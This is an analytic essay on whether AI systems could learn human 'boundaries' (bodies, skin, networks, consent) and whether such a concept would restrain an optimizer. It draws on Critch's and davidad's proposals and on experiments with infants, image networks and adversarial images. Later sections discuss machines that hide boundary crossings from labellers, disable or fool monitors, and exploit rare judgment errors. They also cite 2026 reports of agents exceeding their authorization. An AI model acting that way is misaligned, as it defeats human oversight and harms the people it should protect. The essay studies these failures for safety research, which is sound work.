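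Barry Smith and Achille Varzi's *The Formal Ontology of Boundaries* draws a distinction that is easier to apply, between "bona fide" boundaries, which are physical, and "fiat" boundaries, which exist because people drew them. Smith gives coastlines and the surface of the skin as examples of bona fide boundaries. The straight border between Colorado and Wyoming is largely a fiat boundary, and a hiker could cross it without noticing a change in the ground. Smith adds that a fiat boundary can be at odds with every physical one.

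Physical boundaries exist even if nobody has drawn them, so observers can find them, as the convergence claim requires. But a person contains many such boundaries. *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries* (Smith and Varzi, 1997) contrasts a ball of perfectly uniform matter, which arguably has no boundaries inside it, with a human body, which has genuine ones around its organs and cells. Physical boundaries are also sometimes missing where people want them. For example, no sharp break separates the hand from the arm, which may be one reason languages divide the limb in different places.

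### Would we believe in objects anyway?

Trenton Merricks argues that there are no baseballs. When a baseball seems to break a window, the atoms arranged like a baseball are enough to break it, so the ball would contribute nothing further. According to *Overdetermination and the Epistemic Argument* (Orensanz, 2023), Merricks also argues that we should at least suspend belief in baseballs. He reasons that the atoms would look and feel the same whether or not they composed anything, so what we see is no evidence that a baseball exists.

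Debunking arguments develop this idea. They explain our beliefs about objects by evolution and culture, without mentioning which objects exist, and conclude that we should not trust those beliefs. *How to be an uncompromising revisionary ontologist* describes how evolution could have produced the beliefs even if they were false. To avoid tigers, an animal has to keep track of tigerish matter. It could represent tigers, pairs of tiger halves that always move together, or combinations of a tiger and a rock, as long as it paid attention to the tiger part. Animals with any of these habits would run away at the same moment. The paper uses this story to explain how reasonable people could be wrong about objects, not to show that they are. Osborne (2015), in *Debunking Rationalist Defenses of Common-Sense Ontology*, uses psychological evidence to attack common sense more directly.

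Convergence among chicks, infants and image networks doesn't answer the debunker, even though it seems unlikely that they would all make the same mistake. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the ordinary view and the view that composition never occurs. On both views, the same particles are in the same places, so the same light reaches every eye and camera. The chance that all these learners will group the woman's parts together is therefore the same on both views, say 90%. Their agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so the odds stay even however many learners agree.

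Agreement is much better evidence about how matter behaves. If the learners had a 90% chance of agreeing when her parts moved together and a 1% chance otherwise, their agreement would multiply the odds that the parts moved together by 90.

Agreement between observers can even help the debunker. *How to be an uncompromising revisionary ontologist* takes the similarity of people's beliefs about objects across cultures as a sign that evolution shaped those beliefs more than culture did. Image networks suggest another explanation that doesn't depend on facts about composition. DINOv2 has no evolutionary history, but it learned to represent which image patches belong together, probably because this helped with its training task.

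In *Conservatism, Counterexamples and Debunking*, Korman replies to critics that only "apprehension", a direct grasp of the facts about objects, would block the argument. The critics ask why causal contact isn't enough, since trees presumably cause people to believe in trees. Merricks would answer that the atoms cause those beliefs, so the appeal to causal contact works only for someone who has already rejected his argument about the window. Apprehension avoids that problem, but it is hard to believe that an image network apprehends facts about composition. If the network can find the groupings without apprehension, its agreement with people is no evidence that people have it.

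Amie Thomasson denies that there is any further fact to grasp beyond how matter is arranged. On her view, the rules for using the word "tiger" guarantee that there is a tiger wherever matter has the right arrangement, so observers who agree about the arrangement agree about the tiger. If she is right, this answers the debunker, but it makes the conditions for being an object so easy to meet that no object is privileged. Thomasson expects that ordinary people would also accept an arbitrary combination, such as a "trog" made up of a dog and a tree trunk, once they had learned the word.

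### What people say makes a whole

Rose and Schaffer (2017), in *Folk Mereology is Teleological*, tested whether people accept such combinations. Participants recruited online read short stories. In one, two political rivals shake hands, and two onlookers disagree about whether the pair have created a new, larger object. Some participants also read that the pair were modeling for a sculpture. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for "yes, they make one thing". The table gives the average answers.

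| Story | Participants | No purpose | With a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people shake hands (a sculptor's model) | 55 | 2.48 | 4.86 |
| Two unfamiliar objects, "gollywags", touch or are glued together (a back support) | 115 | 3.85 | 5.15 |
| Two mice or unfamiliar animals are glued together (a bomb detector) | 204 | 3.00 | 4.70 |
| An avalanche scatters rocks on a lawn (a decoration) | 169 | 3.05 | 5.05 if the owner leaves them there, 5.84 if he rearranges them |

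Glue made no detectable difference compared with mere contact, and neither did naming the combination. In another story, a man ties two ropes together to drag away a water heater. When the heater moved, 63% of participants said he had made a single object, compared with 36% when it didn't. This effect was smaller, and the sample was 68 people.

Rose and Schaffer also had a character explain that two people always compose a larger object, whether or not they touch, and that we just don't usually talk about it. They report that the 29 participants strongly disagreed, contrary to Thomasson's prediction. (Their average of 1.88 would mean the opposite on the scale from their first handshake study, so they presumably reversed the scale.) They conclude that people's judgments about composition rest on an unscientific tendency to see purposes throughout nature, and that metaphysicians should ignore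 those judgments. In *Mentalizing Objects* (2021), Rose goes further, placing purpose and agency at the core of how people conceive of objects.

Korman and Carmichael (2017), in *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does it Matter?*, offer other explanations of the results. Participants may have been responding to somebody's intention to make something rather than to the thing's purpose. A child who stacks her stuffed animals into an "animal pyramid" intends to make a thing, even if she says it isn't for anything. The stories may also have led participants to picture different scenes. Two glued mice could be flailing, tail to belly, but mice that find bombs quickly are probably running side by side. Some of the wording was suggestive, such as calling the two politicians "a model". The answers may also have been guesses, since 15 of the 28 people who read about the sculptor chose 3,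 4 or 5.

Intentions alone don't easily explain the ropes case, because the man intended the same thing in both versions. Korman and Carmichael suggest that the maker may also have to succeed, which would fit the result but bring their explanation closer to Rose and Schaffer's. Their objection to the conclusion is stronger. Artifacts do have purposes, so it isn't unscientific to consider a back support's purpose. They also argue that philosophers can rely on their own intuitions, which do not always follow purpose. Two radios, one on the ground and one in a spacecraft, serve a purpose together but don't seem to compose anything, and a pebble seems to be one thing even though it serves no purpose.

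If purpose affects these judgments, people might count the woman and her phone as one thing after reading that the phone stores her memories, and as two after reading only that she is holding it. The boundaries a machine learned from such answers would then depend partly on how the case was described. But Rose and Schaffer allow that contact and cohesion may matter more when people can see the objects, so their results do not undermine the experiments in which infants grouped things that moved together.

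### Privileged for the purpose of prediction

A boundary can be privileged for predictors, even if it has no special place in metaphysics, when observers who draw it elsewhere make worse predictions or need longer descriptions across many of the things they want to predict. Dennett's real patterns are privileged in roughly this sense. For example, someone who denies that particles ever compose larger objects and someone who thinks any combination of particles composes one can agree that when a woman gets off a train, the particles in her body will leave together and half of her seat will not go with them.

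The convergence claim requires no more than this. Even if some boundaries were metaphysically privileged, observers might not converge on them. If living things were the only composite objects in the world, a satellite that cannot detect the woman would still miss her.

The match claim does need more support, because a boundary that is useful for prediction might enclose nothing worth protecting. Metaphysics alone would not provide that support, since van Inwagen's answer gives a cabbage the same metaphysical standing as a woman, and a boulder's surface is as physical as her skin. The claim needs an ethical premise, perhaps that she can suffer or that she makes choices about her own life.

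The restraint claim also needs more, in its case a fact about the optimizer's objective or the limits on its actions. An optimizer could be certain that the woman was the only composite object in the carriage and still have no reason to leave her alone.

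## Which protected boundaries observers would agree on

Testing the match claim requires a list of the boundaries that people want protected. Critch's list is broad. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, it includes membranes, skin, fences, firewalls, national borders and the sustained separation of two social groups.

Critch also conjectures, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, that respect for boundaries is a "Schelling" concept, meaning one that different parties can settle on without discussion because each expects the others to do the same. Two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the clock for this reason. Any party that can measure information flow could check whether something had crossed a membrane, whereas a taste for opera is hard to explain to a stranger with a very different mind. Critch therefore thinks preserving boundaries could play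 a special role in bargaining. He labels the conjecture as speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it.

The conjecture explains how strangers could verify a violation once they know which boundary counts, but it doesn't help them choose the boundary, since they could measure the flow across a woman's skin or her town's limits equally well. Critch's leakage formulas also assume an observer who already knows everything inside the system, so an inspector who applied them exactly would have to look inside the boundary she was checking, a problem Critch doesn't discuss.

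davidad asks less of boundaries. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions) says that keeping a certain set of features near zero would make human survival very likely, and that people could probably manage this with technology within reach of science. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* includes his sketch of where a suitable rule, Q, would lie. In slightly plainer words, it reads:

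Everything humanity would endorse on full reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

A machine that obeyed every principle on the left would also obey Q, and obeying Q would be enough to keep it from killing everyone. Q could therefore be much simpler than a complete ethics. He expects a rule based on boundaries to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the person's Markov blanket.

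In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says he wants to formalize injunctions against harming people, against disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding them from cooperation. He follows the philosopher Garrett Cullity in keeping the three separate. For example, a nurse who vaccinates a man against his will may prevent harm, but she disrespects his autonomy.

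### The research programme in late 2026

davidad pursued this plan at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, puts its budget at £59 million. The original idea was that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks mathematical guarantees of safety.

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that he stopped funding specialised AI for the project because he expected general systems to have the same abilities soon. ARIA (2026) reports that he handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge. Ammann writes in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds tools that help AI agents produce software and models with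 machine-checked proofs, starting with cybersecurity. Its latest funding call opened on 4 September 2026, and it is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann's thesis does not propose agents' boundaries as a safety specification. The programme has come closest to Critch's list with a formally verified firewall, which was davidad's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025. But engineers decide where a firewall goes, so a successful demonstration would not show that a machine can find boundaries by itself.

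davidad's own views have changed more. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says his plan assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI safely, which he no longer considers politically feasible. In *Dialogue*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he claims that leading language models have grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. If so, they might have less need of a minimal rule about boundaries. Alfour denies that people or language models have found any such abstraction. davidad's confidence comes largely from talking to the models, and he accepts that this will make some readers suspicious.

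### Four tests

A machine would be most likely to find a boundary unaided if the boundary passed four tests:

- **Low leakage.** Little information passes between inside and outside without going through the boundary.
- **Agreement.** People from different cultures, animals and trained networks put it in the same place.
- **Stability across scales.** Observers who divide the world more finely or more coarsely still draw a line there.
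- **Independence from law and custom.** It would stay where it is if laws and habits changed.

The table applies these tests to eight things that people want protected. E marks verdicts that rest on evidence, mainly the experiments on infants, animals, adults and image networks. J marks judgements based on reasoning about examples.

| Boundary | Low leakage | Agreement | Stability across scales | Independence from law and custom |
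|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living body | Partly (J) | Mostly (E) | Partly (E) | Mostly (E) |
| Skin surface | Partly (J) | Partly (E) | Partly (J) | Yes (J) |
| Decision-making | Partly (J) | Partly (E) | No (J) | Partly (J) |
| Private information | No (J) | No (J) | No (J) | No (J) |
| Home and other property | Partly (J) | No (J) | Partly (J) | No (J) |
| Community | No (J) | No (J) | No (J) | No (J) |
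| State | No (J) | No (J) | Partly (J) | No (J) |
| Computer network | Mostly (J) | Partly (J) | Partly (J) | Partly (J) |

Observers would agree most on the boundary of the living body. Infants, chicks and newly sighted people all group things that move together, and chicks could not have learned this from law or custom. The agreement is not exact, because the same rule counts a coat or a wheelchair as part of the body. People who outline a photograph in more detail mostly keep the larger outlines, so observers who divide the world more finely still keep the body's edge, but an epidemiologist who counts households does not. The boundary also leaks, because although most of what a person learns arrives through the senses, a dose of radiation can change someone without being sensed.

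The skin is a leakier boundary than the body as a whole, since food, air and many poisons enter through the gut or lungs without piercing it. It is a physical surface that doesn't depend on law. But other people usually see the outline of a person's clothes, and the rubber hand illusion can shift even the person's own sense of where their hand is. Under a microscope, the surface is a mix of dead cells, sweat and bacteria with no single edge.

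An injunction about autonomy would protect a person's decision-making, but observers find this harder to identify than her body. Infants attribute goals to a plain box, while adults disagree about whether a monkey is a person or whether a chatbot has experiences. A leakage test would detect a device that altered her brain directly but not a lie, because a lie reaches her through her eyes and ears, as the definition allows. The neurons that make a particular choice have no clear boundary, and on a larger scale the decision-maker may be a committee. The law also settles part of the question, such as the age at which someone can consent to an operation.

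Private information fails every test. If a woman's sister tests positive for a rare gene variant that carriers pass to each child with a probability of one half, the woman's own chance of having it rises from almost nothing to about 50%, although nobody has looked at her records. Scale matters too. If a firm with two employees publishes its average pay, each can work out what the other earns, but the average for 10,000 employees reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Customs also differ. Norway makes its residents' taxable incomes public, while many countries keep tax returns confidential.

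A home has walls that block sight and sound fairly well, and observers can find them without consulting anyone. The walls of her flat still appear on a plan that shows every room, though not on a map of city blocks. Ownership is harder to observe. A rented flat can look exactly like an owned one, a fence can stand a metre from the legal line, and her savings have no physical boundary.

Information constantly crosses the boundaries of communities and states, because people phone relatives elsewhere and broadcasts reach other countries. Provinces nest inside a state, so a more detailed map keeps the state's border, although a map of continents may not. Communities overlap instead of nesting, because a person can belong to one community with her neighbours and another with her colleagues. Some communities and states end at a mountain range or a coast, but an observer who saw only the mountains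 could not tell which ranges were borders.

A computer network can leak very little, because engineers can send all its traffic through one firewall and record it. An observer with those records could often find where the network ends, and the network may contain smaller ones. But the records alone would not show who was allowed in. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports a British minister's account of an incident in Australia in which an OpenAI agent obtained information from a government website without authorisation. An authorised visitor might have received the same information over the same wires.

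Only the body, the skin and the computer network fail no test outright. This would support the match claim if a rule protecting these boundaries also protected what people care about, but surgery shows that it might not.

### The surgeon's cut

davidad's example is a patient who consents to let a surgeon cut her open and remove a cancerous tumour. A machine that protected skin and nothing else would stop the scalpel, whatever the patient wanted. If a stranger made an identical cut without her consent, it would be an assault. The wound is the same in both cases, so a rule that looks only at the surface cannot distinguish them.

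Critch's measure of infiltration captures part of the difference. Suppose the patient is equally likely to agree or refuse, and the surgeon operates only if she agrees. Once she has answered, an observer who knows her present state, including her memory of the answer, can predict whether she will be cut, so the surroundings add 0 bits of information about it. If an attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to cut her, the surroundings add 1 bit, because only the attacker knows the result. But if he tells her the result beforehand, the surroundings again add 0 bits, even though she never agreed to be cut.

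Critch therefore asks, as he did of the paramecia, whether a crossing follows from the agent's own decision rule. A surgeon who waits for the patient's answer lets her decision rule determine whether he cuts, while the attacker does not. This test explains the basic case well, and it implies that the protected thing is a combination of the patient's body and her ability to decide what happens to it.

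But people also follow their decision rules under threat. If a man with a knife demands a woman's bag, she sees the knife and her rule leads her to hand the bag over. The rule may predict her action perfectly, but she has still been robbed. Critch comes closer to an answer when he writes that an AI system people need to correct should not mess with their perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that diminishes their autonomy. That would rule out threatening someone with a knife, and also a surgeon inventing a tumour. But a surgeon who describes a real tumour also changes the patient's perceptions, so somebody still has to distinguish information from interference.

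Timing is also a problem because Critch's decision rule covers one step at a time. The patient agrees on Monday but is unconscious when the surgeon operates on Tuesday, so her agreement has to remain valid while she can neither confirm nor withdraw it. If an ambulance brings in an unconscious stranger, doctors may operate even though he hasn't agreed to anything. Most people would accept both operations, but the second relies on a guess about what he would have said.

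Lakin thinks consent removes the conflict in the surgeon's case, but not in every case. Alfour, discussing genetic changes to future humans, argues that it is very hard to consent fully to self-modification. Brain surgery that would change what a patient wants raises a similar problem, because the patient may judge the result differently before and after the operation. davidad thinks Critch's full vision of protocols for opening boundaries would be strictly better than his own approach if it worked, but did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

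Critch points to the Belmont Report, which sets out ethical principles for research on human subjects in the United States, as an existing set of rules that protects autonomy against a powerful institution. He considers it one of the clearest statements of how science, which he describes as a kind of superhuman intelligence, should treat people. The report shows that people can write such a norm down and apply it. It is weaker evidence that different observers would converge on the norm, because the people who wrote it already knew what consent meant, and its force comes partly from law.

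### Boundaries that somebody has to choose

Observation doesn't settle some questions about boundaries, even for the living body, so people have to decide them. A commenter on davidad's dialogue with Lakin, who had already conceded that people must choose the boundaries of property and municipalities, asks when a fetus gets a boundary of its own and whether euthanasia always violates one. Another commenter, responding to Critch, adds the cases of people who gradually lose their agency as they die and of two people locked in a tiny closet, who cannot keep any personal space. This commenter would start from the situation and the goal and ask which boundaries would be effective. Someone else objects that people don't "set" boundaries at all.

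The debate between davidad and Alfour shows how hard the question about the fetus is. davidad assigns almost no moral weight to abortion in the first few weeks and severe weight once the fetus could survive independently. Alfour replies that many people see moral weight from the start, and that most babies could not survive without their parents either. davidad thinks incubation technology changes the question, but Alfour doubts that it would change much. They could agree on every fact about a pregnancy and still disagree about when a rule should begin to protect someone new.

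The first commenter suspects that the boundaries nobody has to choose may be enough to preserve life. For the others, the commenter sees an advantage in choosing boundaries that the law already protects, because systems built to match them would be easier to deploy. However, what counted as a violation would then differ between countries and change whenever the law was amended. That is reasonable for property, but it is alarming when the boundary is a person's body.

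Lakin and davidad also agree that clean air and clean water probably need separate rules. Air enters a person's lungs with every breath, so a rule protecting her boundary cannot simply forbid air from crossing it. The commenter asks whether the carbon dioxide from his own breath counts as a violation, and how much alcohol he could give someone before that counted as one. And if each of 1,000 chimneys adds a thousandth of a lethal dose to a town's air, no single chimney does noticeable harm, but together they kill people. The town needs a limit on the total, and the position of people's skin does not determine that limit.

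### Concepts built with people's help

The main alternative to relying on convergence is davidad's plan to have people help create the machine's list of entities, perhaps with boundaries as a layer of interpretation on top. He also considers building the general concept of a boundary into the machine so that it is more likely to include people among its entities.

This suits the cases that the four tests leave unsettled. People could write into the model that a signed form permits one operation and not another, or that a network is closed to visitors without a password, even if no machine would have discovered either rule. Ammann describes tools that would help people and AI write such specifications together and would show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. The thesis also calls for people with different interests to deliberate over acceptable risks. It rightly treats this as a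 matter of legitimacy, because whoever defines "consent" for a powerful machine decides a great deal for everyone else.

The plan depends on people being able to check what the machine's concepts mean. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, davidad imagines thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing a model of the world with AI assistance. He thinks this is possible because the best scientific theories have short descriptions, even when the proofs built on them are too complicated for anyone to follow. The argument is fairly convincing for power grids and supply chains, but less so for consent and property, which courts have spent centuries refining through exceptions. davidad is confident in contained AI only for uses where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard, and he estimates that problems with specifiable, unique answers account for just 5 to 12% of GDP.

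The plan may also have come too late for its original purpose. davidad says a strategy for keeping dangerous superintelligence from being deployed would need to be ready now, but he expects the first useful modelling tools at the end of 2027.

Convergence still matters when people are involved, because a definition of "patient" does not specify which of a machine's measurements come from one. If the machine already groups a patient's parts as people do, they can point to a few examples and expect it to recognise the next patient. If it groups her with the operating table, they would have to correct it case by case and could miss cases they had not thought of. Convergence on bodies would therefore make the human work much easier, but people would still have to supply the rules about permission.

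## Whether a shared boundary restrains an optimizer

A burglar and a locksmith have the same concept of a locked door. Both can tell whether it is bolted and how much force would break the bolt. The locksmith uses this knowledge to keep strangers out, while the burglar uses it to get in, and perhaps to choose a house, since people lock up what they value. A strong enough lock stops the burglar regardless of what he wants.

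Having a concept of a boundary, using it in an objective and being limited by it are separate things. A robotic mower that stops at a buried wire is limited by a boundary it has no concept of. A machine can also have a boundary in its objective without being limited by it. If it loses 10 points for crossing someone's boundary, it will still choose a plan that crosses the boundary and gains 11 points elsewhere. If its objective is to minimize the total number of crossings, it might cross one person's boundary to prevent two other crossings. A strict limit would exclude from the search every plan that crosses a boundary, however well the plan scored.

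Several reports in 2026 described AI agents that went beyond what their operators had authorized, but those actions do not show whether the agents misunderstood the limits of their authorization or ignored them. A better concept of those limits would help only if the agents had misunderstood them.

### What a shared concept makes easier

A shared concept of a boundary might make it easier for people to specify a limit, check whether a machine has understood it, and bargain over it. This is the most plausible version of the claim that a shared boundary restrains an optimizer.

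Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that natural abstractions could make it easier to specify what an AI should protect. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nobody could use it to protect them without first working out which molecules belong to a tree. Many trained networks represent "tree" much more simply, for example by the activity of a single artificial neuron. Someone who wanted such a network to protect trees would only have to find that neuron. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too.

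His main subject was human values, which he considered harder to place because they are properties of people rather than things in their own right. He put the probability at about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values simply. If such systems did, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training would lead one to pursue those values. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. Most of his doubt was therefore about whether a system that had the concept would use it. A person's body may be easier to represent than her values, but a system would still have to use that concept.

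The step is difficult because training data only approximate what people want. Suppose people watch recordings of a machine at work and label each action as crossing someone's boundary or not. They can't label a crossing they don't notice, so "crossings that people notice" fits the labels better than "crossings". A machine that learned the first concept would have reason to hide its crossings. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough to point to the right concept but too noisy for the machine to learn how people produced the labels. He concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that developers cannot robustly give a system the intended goal however well they specify it.

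A shared concept of the boundary would also help people check the machine. They could compare its judgments with their own, or look inside it for the part that represents the boundary. Wentworth warns that nobody yet knows what kind of thing to look for in the case of values. If researchers did find the boundary's representation, they could build a monitor that blocked any plan the machine represented as crossing the boundary. The monitor would not depend on what the machine wanted, as long as the machine could not disable it or disguise its plans.

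The argument about bargaining comes from *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022). Theories of bargaining usually require a fallback for each side, meaning what it will have if the talks fail. John Nash proposed a solution that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and each has a fallback of 20. They split the total evenly, since each then gains 30 and no other division gives a larger product than 30 × 30. If the first party can destroy the second's fallback, the solution becomes 60 to 40, so being able to make this threat gains the first party 10 units.

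Critch points out that a fallback stays fixed only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. For many people the fallback is to go home, which works because walls and social norms protect the home. He suggests that negotiators can therefore use boundaries to identify each side's fallback. Knowing the fallbacks makes a bargain easier to define but doesn't protect them. One of Critch's readers says that without such protection, when a bargain fails, the parties may escalate the conflict and then bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries.

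Fear of losing future cooperation might provide some protection. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* uses game theory to argue that it makes sense for boundaries to last. But an argument based on what individuals gain from respecting boundaries applies only when they do gain. An optimizer that could take all 100 units by force and needed nothing from people afterwards would have little reason to leave them a fallback.

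### Knowing where to cross

An accurate concept of a boundary is at least as useful to someone who wants to cross it as to someone who wants to respect it. If the boundary of the woman on the train leaked nothing, anyone who controlled what reached her eyes, her ears and the rest of her passive boundary would control every outside influence on her. Low leakage makes a boundary easy to find, and a manipulator who finds it learns which few channels to control.

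A manipulator that could simulate a person's brain might not need the boundary to predict her, but it would still need a channel to influence her through. Convergence could increase the risk of manipulation, because any machine that learned the same boundary would also learn where those channels were.

### One disagreement in a thousand

Suppose that developers have nevertheless made the boundary a strict limit on the machine's search. The limit can be only as good as the machine's judgments of what crosses it. Imagine that a person and the machine each say whether a plan crosses the woman's boundary, and that they disagree about one plan in a thousand. Someone who knows the machine's answer then has at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the person's:

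0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011

Their concepts are almost the same by this measure, but it is an average, as is the error in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about when two observers' concepts must match. Someone who asks the machine about a single plan has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting an answer the person would reject. An optimizer uses the machine's answer for every plan it considers. If it compares 10,000 independent plans, the machine's answer will differ from the person's on about ten, and the chance that it differs on none is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

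How much these disagreements matter depends on whether the errors fall at random and whether the wrongly approved plans score higher than the others. Suppose the person judges that half of the 10,000 plans cross the boundary. If the errors are random, about five of the ten disagreements will be crossings that the machine approves, and about five will be harmless plans that it rejects. The machine then chooses the highest-scoring of the roughly 5,000 plans it approves.

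- If crossing the boundary has no effect on a plan's score, the chance that the chosen plan is a crossing is still about 1 in 1,000.
- If every crossing scores higher than every harmless plan, the machine chooses a crossing whenever it has wrongly approved at least one. This happens in about 99.3% of searches.

Most tasks probably fall between these extremes. But people tend to set limits where others could gain by crossing them, so relying on the first case would be unwise. For example, a contractor laying a cable may find that the cheapest route runs through somebody's garden.

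The errors may not fall at random either. Suppose the 10,000 plans are 100 groups of near-identical ones, and the machine is right or wrong about a whole group at a time. It then has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of making no errors in the search. But errors could also be concentrated among unusual plans, which the machine had little data about. An optimizer that searched widely for high scores might consider many of those.

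Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that some definitions hold up under this kind of pressure. He imagines engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. If they only ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal ones, a clever eavesdropper may still learn something. Suppose an internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the radio leaks its square. The correlation is zero, but the leak carries 0.92 bits of information, and an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the signal exactly. If the engineers achieve zero mutual information instead, even a clever eavesdropper can learn nothing about the internal signals from the radio signal.

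Critch defines leakage in terms of mutual information, so in theory his definition has the same strength. In practice, a machine would have to estimate the leakage from limited data. The estimate could be wrong in rare situations missing from the data, and an optimizer could exploit the error even though the definition is sound.

### Actions that change the cases

The person and the machine disagreed on one in a thousand of the cases they faced before the machine acted, but the machine's actions can change which cases arise.

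Suppose a machine manages a hospital's equipment. It agrees with the staff about what counts as interfering with a patient's body, except that it treats an implanted heart monitor as hospital property. Only one in a thousand of its decisions involves an implant, so the staff hardly notice the difference. The machine then finds that implants are cheaper than bedside monitors and orders many more of them. If half its decisions now involve implants, it and the staff disagree about half its decisions, although neither has changed its concept of a body. The machine was looking for savings, not disagreement, but the savings happened to involve cases where the two concepts had seldom been compared.

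*Why Agent Foundations?* describes the broader problem as a failure to generalize, because optimization tends to push the world into conditions where nobody has tested the concept. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, similarly notes that two correlated features can stop being correlated once someone optimizes for one of them. This is a problem for the convergence claim, since almost all the evidence for it comes from the world as it is now. Infants and image networks may agree about the edges of bodies because bodies nearly always hold together and move as one. A technology that changed this, such as an implant controlled from another building, could leave observers disagreeing about where the boundary lies.

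The theorem about matching concepts assumes that people and the machine make the same predictions, so it doesn't guarantee that their concepts will match for something new that the machine has built and can predict better than people can.

### Images made to cause disagreement

Researchers have used image networks to test something close to the argument about searches. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong answer. After the change, a photograph of an elephant may still look like an elephant to people, while a network labels it a clock. Networks can match or exceed people's accuracy on standard collections of photographs and still make these mistakes, so high average agreement does not prevent a search from finding exceptions.

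It is less clear whether such images affect people too. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often predict how a machine would label them, even when the images looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputed the result's importance. Agreement between people and networks fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for factors including the choice of images and the answers on offer. The participants seemed to have made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

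Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later found, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), that image alterations designed to mislead networks also had some influence on people. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) altered images to change activity in monkeys' visual cortex. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used images on the boundaries between a network's categories to reveal and manipulate differences in how people see them.

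These results are some evidence for convergence, since the same alteration would be unlikely to sway both a person and a network if they had nothing in common. But they also weaken the case that a shared boundary would restrain an optimizer. If an optimizer can change both the machine's verdict and that of the person checking it, the two may agree that a harmful plan is harmless.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The test used four networks trained to resist small alterations. For each image, a program took two of the networks and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car", then searched an image generator's output for a picture that the first network would confidently classify as a lion and the second as a race car. Each search compared up to 11,000 pictures, in rounds of 22.

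The searches produced 1,008 images, and ten people chose between the two categories for each one. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine about 85–87% of the time. Each network matched people's choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time on the images made to target it, which is about chance. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched them about half the time.

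The design guaranteed that the four networks would average 50%, because each answer agrees with exactly one of the two networks. But individual networks could have scored far from 50%. If one had categorized images much as people do, it could have matched their answers on most of its images while the others did worse.

Seventeen other networks, which the searches had not targeted, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Much of the failure was therefore specific to the targeted network, but some of it also occurred in the others.

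The experiment was about naming things in strange artificial pictures, so it does not show that a search could make a network misjudge where a body ends. Researchers could test this, because the search method needs only a network's outputs and would also work on outlines. The comparison may also overstate how reliable human vision is. Reznik and colleagues note that human vision may have similar weaknesses, which are hard to find because nobody can easily run thousands of searches against one person's visual system.

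### Margins, extra observers and shorter searches

One reply is to add a margin of safety by having the machine reject any plan with more than, say, a 5% chance of crossing a boundary. This would exclude many doubtful cases, but it works only if the machine is unsure when it is wrong. In a sample of the images that Reznik and colleagues made, the two networks gave their assigned categories an average probability of 99% when they compared only those two categories. At most one network can have been right about each image, so many of their mistakes would have passed the 5% test.

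Training a network to resist small alterations also creates a kind of margin, because the network learns to give the same answer to all slightly altered versions of an image. Reznik and colleagues' program bypassed this margin by generating new images instead of slightly altering existing ones. Among the 17 other networks, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that those better at resisting alterations agreed more with people.

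A machine that keeps a physical margin of half a metre around people can tolerate small errors about where an arm ends, but the margin doesn't protect anyone the machine fails to recognize as a person. A wide margin also prevents useful work, such as helping a patient out of bed.

Another reply is to require several observers to approve each plan. Suppose each of three observers wrongly approves one plan in a thousand. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly approve only one plan in a billion, and a search through 10,000 plans has a 0.001% chance of finding one. But if a tenth of each observer's errors are shared by all three, they will all wrongly approve about one plan in 10,000, and the same search has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

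Observers who converge on a concept are less likely to make independent errors. If they learned it from similar data, they may also miss the same things, as birds and people both overlook a camouflaged moth. The networks in the 2026 experiment agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time on the artificial images, so their mistakes were far from identical. A panel of them might therefore catch errors that one would miss. However, if a plan needed the panel's approval, the optimizer would in effect be searching for plans that misled the whole panel. Neth adds that even a set of measures can leave out things that matter if nobody can measure them.

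Developers could also make the optimizer search less. If it compares 100 plans instead of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it meets no disagreement. This reduces the risk of each decision, but over 100 such decisions the optimizer still compares 10,000 plans. It may also produce worse results than a rival's optimizer that searches more, which gives its owners a reason to relax the restriction.

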